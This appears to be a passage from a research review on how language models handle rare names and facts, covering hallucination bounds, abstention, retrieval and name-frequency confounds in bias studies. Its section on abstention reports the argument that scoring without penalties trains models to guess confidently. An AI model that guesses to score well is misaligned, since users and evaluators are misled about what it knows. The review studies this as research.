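*Beyond Questions* (2026) distinguishes precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, from recall, the share of the known facts that the model supplies. The study divided subjects into three groups by how many statements the database Wikidata contains about them, then sampled 200 from each.

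| Model | Measure | Obscure | Middling | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.4 supplied fewer of the facts about obscure subjects than about better-known ones, but a larger share of what it wrote was correct. It may have left out more low-confidence facts. DeepSeek V3.2 also supplied fewer of the facts about obscure subjects, but a smaller share of what it wrote was correct, so models don't always make fewer claims when they have less information.

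Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested knowledge of academic papers. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored the references for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula gives 0.57 for a topic with a million works and 0.25 for a topic with a thousand. By this formula, a tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raises the score about as much as doubling the size of the model. The formula explains 60% of the variation in the scores.

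Across all 24 topics, the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model whose size was public, had almost no correlation with the number of works on each topic (0.02). It scored 0.90 on climate change, which had about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32. Rarity aside, the second task is harder because there are only 32 works from which to name ten. The low score on that topic therefore isn't evidence that scores decline steadily as topics become rarer.

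Qwen3 8B seems to have used common surnames when it didn't know the right ones. Its 236 references had only 62 different surnames for first authors, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. If the model had overfitted rare names, those names might have appeared where they didn't belong.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions that small models answered wrongly with a probability of at least 95%. For Mistral-7B, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At rank 42, the right answer would be very unlikely to appear even in many attempts. Badhe and colleagues add that common methods of generating text discard the least probable tokens. The two question sets differ in more than the popularity of their subjects, but the result suggests that the model had learned little about the obscure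 ones, rather than ranking the right answer just below a wrong one.

### Why facts seen once predict false statements

Even a model with a perfect memory may produce false statements about obscure people. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this for facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all of them true.

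| Number of people | Times the text states each birthday | Total statements |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

If a training text contains 1,000 birthday statements about 420 people, and 200 of those people's birthdays appear only once, then 20% of the statements are the only source for the birthday they give. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the other 999 didn't contain that birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind should concern birthdays that the training text doesn't contain. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of facts seen exactly once (200) by the total number of statements (1,000), not by the number of people (420).

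A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if it generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in natural text. To match new text, it has to devote about 20% of its birthday statements to birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false, or about 19.9% of all its birthday statements. The general result is

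rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The model may have memorised all 420 birthdays, including those it saw once. Its false statements are about people whose birthdays it never saw. The number of facts seen once only helps to estimate how many such people there are. In Feldman's theory, by contrast, examples seen once matter because a learner has to remember them in case they come up again.

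A model so overfitted that it could only repeat the 420 birthdays in its training text would make no false statements about birthdays, so an invented birthday is not a sign of overfitting. But such a model would be badly calibrated and would give every new birthday a probability of zero.

The proof assumes that unseen facts are about equally likely, that each training document contains at most one fact, and that the model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala note that the argument doesn't cover arithmetic, or facts that usually appear several times, such as the titles of academic papers. The false references that Smith and colleagues found may therefore have another cause, such as limited capacity.

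*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in experiments and found that the exact effect of facts seen once varied considerably with the type and size of model and with the data. It therefore treats the bound as a guide to the general pattern rather than a formula for predicting error rates.

### When a model can abstain

The proof doesn't make false answers inevitable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to questions and to answers such as "I don't know". They point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but is a very poor model of ordinary text.

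Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and the model accepts a statement if its probability is above a certain threshold. Then

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − calibration error

The model can't do better than chance on this test for birthdays missing from the training text, so it also can't reliably write true statements about them. It may do well on both tasks when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does.

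Pretraining does little to teach a model to abstain, because text that begins "Maryam's birthday is" rarely goes on to say that the writer doesn't know. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but its output then matches ordinary text less closely. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI results showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after such training.

To abstain at the right times, a model needs an internal signal of whether it knows the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models do have such signals. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. If the model had overfitted the name to one date, it would probably have repeated that date. The changing answers fit better with a model that had learned that a date should follow but not which one.

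The way developers score answers matters too. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. If each wrong answer instead costs c points and the model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score from guessing = p − c(1 − p)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores zero, a model should abstain when its chance of being right is below c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. For a random guess at a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests have no penalty for wrong answers, so developers who train models to score well also train them to guess.

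### When memory and the prompt disagree

A model that has overfitted a rare name should stick to what it has memorised about the name even when the prompt contradicts it. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, created such conflicts with prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, then asked for the capital. GPT-2 and Pythia models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was frequently mentioned, and also when the false capital was a frequently mentioned city.

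Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment with 31 models and 218 countries, estimating how often each country is mentioned from a general collection of text. In 17 models, memorised answers were clearly more common for frequently mentioned countries. Seven more showed a weaker trend in the same direction, six showed no clear trend, and one showed a very slight opposite trend. The table gives the share of memorised answers in some of these models.

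| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Ministral-3 14B, base version | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, base version | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |

Rare names make most models more likely to follow the prompt, the opposite of the effect expected from overfitting. But a model can't stick to a capital it has never learned. When the prompt contained no false statement, models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled at least 85% of the capitals, and the ones they missed were probably mostly those of rarely mentioned countries.

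Gaps in what Pythia-12B had memorised can't explain the whole effect. Even if all the capitals it hadn't memorised belonged to the rarest 30% of countries, it would still have memorised about half the capitals in that group. It gave the memorised answer for only about 14% of the group, so it must often have followed the prompt even when it had memorised the capital.

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the effect of frequency may disappear in the larger Qwen3 models because they trained on 36 trillion tokens, enough to learn even the rare countries thoroughly. Alternatively, the frequency estimates may not match Qwen3's training text. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it almost never gave the memorised answer, so frequency could make little difference. When the researchers replaced the question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it gave the memorised answer 95%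 of the time. A different wording might therefore reveal an effect of frequency.

The test is limited as evidence about people, because even a rarely mentioned country probably occurs far more often in training text than most people's full names. Fouilhé and colleagues also tested conflicts about 532 athletes and their sports, but they analysed the effect of frequency only for countries. Repeating that analysis for the athletes, using only facts that each model recalls without a conflict, would better test whether models overfit rare names.

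### Learning from varied documents

*FictionalQA* is closer to the case of a rarely mentioned person because its documents describe invented people and events. GPT-4o wrote a fact sheet for each event, then several documents about it in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. The researchers trained existing Llama and Gemma models further on a mixture of 5% fictional text and 95% ordinary web text.

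In one experiment, researchers held back from training some of the documents about every event. The loss on these documents fell and then rose as training went on, so the models were overfitting even though the documents described the same invented people as the training text. But the lowest loss was only slightly higher when the held-back documents described entirely different events. Much of what the models learned, and perhaps much of the overfitting, therefore concerned the general style and content of the documents rather than particular names.

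The models memorised the fact sheets quickly, but the fact sheets did the least to improve their answers to multiple-choice questions about the events. Training on the varied documents helped much more, which fits Hubble's results on reworded biographies.

However, the comparison with the fact sheets doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because there were only about 66 fact sheets and each one appeared in training far more often than any of the other documents. Training on the documents also improved answers about events that the researchers had left out, though by slightly less, so some of the improvement must come from learning what the fictional documents tend to contain rather than from learning particular facts.

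### Looking up rare facts

A model doesn't need to have memorised a fact that is in its prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. People had also done best on those questions. In practice, a system first has to find the right paragraph, and rare names can make that difficult.

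Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, compared several search methods on PopQA. BM25 looks for passages that share words with the question. Contriever converts questions and passages into vectors and looks for passages whose vectors are similar to the question's. RPDR trains Contriever further on automatically generated questions about rare subjects. The table shows how often GPT-3.5, an old model, answered correctly with each method.

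| Source of information | Rare subjects | Less common subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 22.7% | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| BM25 | 30.5% | 31.8% | 42.6% |
| Contriever | 29.7% | 41.5% | 52.7% |
| RPDR | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.1% |

All three methods helped with rare subjects. BM25 made answers about other subjects worse, presumably because it often supplied misleading passages for questions that GPT-3.5 could already answer.

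Contriever can confuse similar names. Asked where John XIX was born, it chose a passage about John X of Antioch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it relied on the common word "John" because its training data had too few examples of the full names. RPDR found the right passage, but it still had trouble with names with unusual characters or structures. Such names accounted for 72% of the failures they examined. A system that chose between RPDR and BM25 for each question found a passage containing the answer in its top ten results for 79.1% of rare subjects, compared with 74.5% for RPDR alone.

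Another remedy is to store rare knowledge in separate weights. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) divided web documents into topics and narrower and narrower subtopics, each with its own block of weights. For each document or question, the system adds the most relevant blocks to a small main model. Each block trains only on documents about its topic, so text on other topics is less likely to overwrite what the block has stored.

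The researchers tested the extra blocks by asking models for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. On the elements that occurred least often in the training text, a model with 1.4 billion weights was right 17% of the time without the blocks and 83% with them. The model with blocks had also trained on twice as much text, but this probably explains little of the improvement. For a smaller model with 410 million weights, doubling the training text raised the average score on tests of specific knowledge only from 40.9% to 41.1%, while adding the blocks as well raised it to 45.9%.

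The separate blocks also worked better than a simple form of retrieval. Under slightly different test conditions, the same small model scored 38.5% alone, 41.6% with passages from Wikipedia, 44.5% with the blocks and 45.7% with both. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the most relevant sixteenth of the stored weights, the model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%, which confirms that the blocks stored much of this knowledge.

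Chemical elements suit this design because a question about one clearly belongs to chemistry. It is harder to tell which topic a question such as "When was Maryam Haddad born?" belongs to, so the system might select the wrong blocks even if the right ones contained the answer.

Further training can also improve a model's memory for rare subjects, but it may help more with popular ones. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tested a method that rewards a model for answers that agree with a collection of text. Across six models, accuracy on PopQA rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 12.3 points for the most popular quarter, which widened the gap between them.

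## Whether frequency explains how models treat people by name

Researchers usually test whether a model treats people differently because of their names by changing only the name in a text and comparing the outputs. The method comes from field experiments on employers. As Nayeem and Rafiei recount, a 2004 experiment found that applicants with names associated with white Americans got about 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants with names associated with Black Americans.

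An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, says that a language model's predictions should ideally stay the same when replacing a name leaves the meaning of the text unchanged. This ideal doesn't suit every question, since, as An and Rudinger point out, a model should give different birth years for Adam Smith and Bessie Smith.

Changing a name to signal a different race or gender can also change how common the name is and how it is tokenised. The 2021 study's counts showed that many names that signal minority groups are rarer in training text, and tokenisers split them more often. An apparent effect of race may therefore be an effect of frequency, or the reverse.

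### Separating race from frequency

Suppose a model scores the same job application under 200 names. It gives the application 80 points if the name is common and 70 if it is rare, whatever race the name signals.

| Names | Common | Rare | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70 names, 80 points each | 30 names, 70 points each | 77 |
| Black | 20 names, 80 points each | 80 names, 70 points each | 72 |

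The overall averages show a racial gap of five points, but there is no gap among common names or among rare names.

It is just as easy to mistake an effect of race for an effect of frequency. If the model gives 80 points to every white name and 70 to every Black name, whatever their frequency, then common names average 77.8 points and rare names 72.7, because more of the common names are white. A researcher who looks only at frequency will find a gap of about five points that is due to race. To separate the two effects, a study needs rare white names and common Black names as well as the more usual common white and rare Black names.

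The model would still be unfair if frequency were the cause. In the first case, Black applicants still score five points lower on average. An and Rudinger make the same point about tokenisation, and add that knowing the cause may suggest a technical solution.

### An and Rudinger's test of race, gender and token count

To separate the effects of demographic group and token count, An and Rudinger divided 686 names by race or ethnicity (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian), gender, and the number of tokens BERT's tokeniser produces (one, two or three). This gave 24 groups, most with 30 names.

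They fine-tuned BERT on Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations. In one question, Kai made a wish and truly believed it would come true, and the model must choose a description of Kai. The right answer, "a believing person", would be the same for any other name.

Starting from 50 of these questions, An and Rudinger generated about 4.8 million new ones by changing words in the correct answers to create wrong answers. For each name and each word, they then calculated

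success rate = wrong answers containing the word that fooled the model / all wrong answers containing the word

For example, when the person in the question was called Nichelle, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", so the word's success rate was about 3.4%. Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a success-rate vector, which shows which words the model too readily associates with that name.

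To compare two groups of names, An and Rudinger averaged three randomly chosen vectors from each group. They then assigned every name to the group with the nearer average and checked how often this was right. If the model treated the groups alike, accuracy should be close to 50%.

Accuracy by chance would be slightly above 50%, because the names used to calculate a central point tend to be close to it. With 30 names per group, unrelated vectors would give about 55%. An and Rudinger allowed for this with a permutation test. They shuffled the names into two arbitrary groups, repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled groups gave a higher accuracy than the real ones.

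Nearly all the real accuracies were close to 100%, and nearly all the differences were statistically significant. Among single-token female names, the test separated Black names from white ones perfectly. It also distinguished Black female names with one token from those with three. Race, gender and token count therefore each made a difference with the other two held fixed. In one exception, BERT treated single-token Asian male and female names alike. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

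Each vector summarises thousands of questions, so small but consistent differences can be enough to separate two groups. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the model treats one group much worse. The test also doesn't measure which group, if either, the differences favour.

An and Rudinger did not hold corpus frequency fixed, so comparing one-token names with three-token names also means comparing common names with rare ones. When they counted 608 names in Wikipedia and BookCorpus, two-token and three-token names had similar frequencies. Comparing those two groups therefore gives better evidence about the effect of splitting a name into more tokens, but An and Rudinger don't discuss that comparison separately.

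Frequency could also contribute to the racial differences, since a white name and a Black name with one token each can still differ greatly in frequency. When An and Rudinger coloured a plot of the vectors by frequency, they saw only weak clustering. This suggests that frequency isn't the main cause, but a plot can't rule out a contribution.

### Name frequency and regional bias in word vectors

Frequency explains much more in a study by van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*. They used word2vec, which doesn't split words, so tokenisation didn't affect the results.

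They first trained a shared model on about a million tweets from across the United States. For each of 214 metropolitan areas, they then trained a copy further on 500,000 local tweets. They measured anti-Black bias in each local model with the word embedding association test (WEAT). For a word w, white names A and Black names B, the test calculates

s(w) = average cos(w, white names) − average cos(w, Black names)

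The bias score is the sum of s(w) over pleasant words minus the sum over unpleasant words. A high score means white names are closer to pleasant words and Black names closer to unpleasant ones.

Van Loon and colleagues compared these scores with five measures of racial attitudes or segregation in the same areas. The coefficients in the table equal correlations when there are no controls. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

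| Regional measure | No controls | Controlling for share of Black residents | Controlling for relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Three of the five original correlations ran in an unexpected direction. For instance, areas with more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores. All five correlations remained significant after standard controls, including poverty, education and population density, but none did once van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to white ones.

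Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains each of the correlations. That is a little too strong for segregation, where the coefficient fell by only about a third, compared with 57% to 74% for the other four measures.

The explanation is that negative words are rarer on average than positive ones, which brings their vectors closer to those of other rare words, including rare names. Word vectors tend to group words by frequency as well as by meaning, as Gong and colleagues also found.

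A small invented example shows how this can produce a bias score. Each vector has three numbers, for frequency, being a name, and pleasantness.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Common white name | (0.3, 1, 0) |
| Rare Black name | (−0.3, 1, 0) |
| Pleasant word | (0.3, 0, 1) |
| Unpleasant word | (−0.3, 0, −1) |

The third number, which represents pleasantness, is zero for both names. But the white name has a cosine similarity of 0.08 with the pleasant word and −0.08 with the unpleasant one, and the Black name has the reverse. The resulting bias score of 0.33 comes entirely from frequency.

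In areas with few Black residents, people mention Black names less often on Twitter, so the local model gives a higher anti-Black score regardless of what people write about them. The same mechanism would predict the link between rarity and unpleasantness that Wolfe and Caliskan reported for BERT. But that link depended on the word list and the model, so the mechanism may be weaker in contextual representations, which Van Loon and colleagues didn't test.

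The study also explains differences between regions rather than all the racial bias in a single collection of text, since authors can write negatively about Black people no matter how often their names occur.

### Names with one famous bearer

A name can be common in training text because of a single person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave language models a first name and examined the next word they predicted. The table shows the probability that the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion weights) gave to the surname of a famous person with that first name. The news prompt began "A new report from CNN says that", and the informal one introduced the named person as the speaker's best friend.

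| Famous person | Rank of first name in the US population | Mentions in news media | Name alone | News prompt | Informal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 15 | 2,844,894 | 70.8% | 99.0% | 34.1% |
| Hillary Clinton | 788 | 373,952 | 80.9% | 91.6% | 46.5% |
| Robert Mueller | 3 | 322,466 | At most 2.1% | 82.2% | At most 16.6% |
| Bernie Sanders | 757 | 97,104 | 66.8% | 95.9% | 24.9% |

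Mueller had more than three times as many mentions as Sanders, but "Robert" alone hardly suggested Mueller because so many other people have that name. How strongly a name suggests one person probably depends on the share of its occurrences that refer to that person, not the number of occurrences.

The model also wrote differently about these names. Shwartz and colleagues had it complete "Donald is a" and similar openings 50 times for each name. They then removed the names and trained classifiers to tell which of two names a completion was about. The average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for Bernie and 0.92 for Donald, but 0.55 across all names. The completions about Donald were also more negative than average (0.55 against 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1).

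These links depend on the training text. This GPT-2 model, trained on web pages, produced the right surname from the first name alone for 51% of people prominent in the news. The original GPT, trained on fiction, did so for none of them.

The informal prompt nearly demonstrates overfitting. Someone's best friend called Donald is unlikely to be Donald Trump, so the model seems to tie the name too closely to one familiar context when it gives "Trump" a probability of 34%. Shwartz and colleagues can't confirm this because they didn't compare the loss on training sentences with the loss on new ones. If this is overfitting, it affects a very common name and results from a lack of variety in the name's contexts, not from rarity.

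Famous people also make it harder to control for a name's frequency. Hillary is an uncommon name in the population but occurs often in the news, so population counts understate how often it appears in training text. Even matching names by their exact counts in the training text could pair "Hillary" with an equally frequent name that refers to thousands of different people. Shwartz and colleagues left open how models treat very uncommon names.

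### Evidence from newer models

Several recent studies of hiring choose names for how clearly they signal a group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) draws names at random from lists of distinctively Black and white names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) uses 400 names in ten groups. The model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names.

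Choosing names in these ways doesn't make the groups' names equally common in training text, so such a gap could reflect frequency, group or both. In a 2024 study, for example, Wei and colleagues asked models to predict how much money one person would entrust to another, and varied the surnames. The leading candidate for a Native American surname, Begay, had 17,553 bearers in the US census, while the leading white one, Miller, had 1,161,437, or 66 times as many.

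In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small open models choose which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about someone celebrating a 45th birthday. They collected 300,000 answers and estimated the effects of popularity, gender, age and race together.

All five models favoured more popular names, while only three favoured names more strongly associated with white people. Moving the more popular name from first to second place multiplied the odds of choosing the second name by up to 3.2, compared with a maximum of about 1.5 for race. Gender had the largest effect of the four factors, with every model favouring female names. The number of tokens seemed to make no difference, so Bhetwal and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

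This is evidence that popularity has an effect separate from race, but it doesn't show how models treat rare names, because the names all came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s or 2010s. Popularity here means the number of babies given a name, not how often it occurs in training text. Writers have had more time to mention people born in the 1980s, so the models' preference for older names could be partly an effect of frequency. The paper is also inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma it tested.

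Nayeem and Rafiei controlled for more. They made 200 pairs of names, each with one singly tokenised name and one split into two or three tokens. The names in a pair signalled the same race and gender and were similar in length and in their number of Florida voters. Models read a description of an applicant or patient, followed by "In one adjective, [name] seems". Nayeem and Rafiei then calculated

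score = sum of (probability of each adjective × its weight)

For a fellowship application, "excellent" has a weight of 5, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For a medical assessment, words that express concern, such as "worried", have positive weights. The table gives the score for the single-token name minus the score for the name split into several tokens, averaged over 100 pairs held out for the final test. The scores were calculated first from a middle layer, then from the model's final output.

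| Task | Qwen3-4B, middle layer | Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | Ministral 3B, middle layer | Average, middle layer | Average, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Medical concern | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

Names that are a single token do not have a general advantage. The positive averages in the middle layers, which Nayeem and Rafiei emphasise, come almost entirely from Qwen. In the output, which is what affects people, the difference reverses for hiring and medical concern and is not significant for fellowships. In a larger test, seven of eight models gave the more favourable adjectives for hiring to names split into several tokens.

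The average difference in the middle layers was positive for all eight combinations of race and gender, so it isn't limited to minority names. The difference was largest for Black names on every task.

Matching names by their number of voters probably didn't make them equally frequent in training text. If two names have the same number of voters but only one has its own token, that one is probably more common in writing. It may also be a surname, a place name or the name of a celebrity. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they couldn't observe how often each name occurred in training. Their comparison therefore separates race and gender from tokenisation better than it separates tokenisation from frequency.

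No study of current models appears to have compared demographic groups while holding both token count and actual training frequency fixed. Researchers could do this with OLMo, whose training text is public.

### Replacing names as a remedy

Developers can also use name substitution to try to reduce differences in how a model treats different names, by training it on the same text with many names swapped in. An and Rudinger tried this by adding copies of the Social IQa training questions with new names, balanced across demographic groups and token counts. This made the training set 16 times larger, enough for each of the 686 names to occur roughly a thousand times.

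Balancing names in fine-tuning did little to make the groups harder to tell apart. An and Rudinger conclude that the differences come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning doesn't easily override them. This is consistent with both frequency and stereotypes as explanations, because balancing names in fine-tuning doesn't change how often they appeared in pretraining. It is not yet known whether balancing the pretraining text would work better.

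Shwartz and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they swapped two names in a question and counted how often the model's answer changed. A large RoBERTa model changed its answer in 9.8% of cases when fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, and in 2.5% when fine-tuned on Winogrande, a set of questions about who or what a sentence refers to. Shwartz and colleagues suspect that the many interchangeable names in Winogrande weakened the model's associations with particular people. But their test is less sensitive than An and Rudinger's success rates, which can detect a bias too small to change the chosen answer.

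Developers can also replace names when a model is in use. Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues, in *What's in a Name?*, found that models based on BERT often gave different results when one name replaced another of the same type. They propose combining the model's predictions for several replacement names. This could reduce the influence of any one name, whether that influence comes from race, frequency or a famous namesake, but it requires running the model several times.

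A later paper proposed fine-tuning a model to give consistent predictions for prompts that differ slightly in wording but have the same meaning. This reduced stereotypes about gender and occupation while preserving performance on question answering, but results on other fairness tests were mixed.
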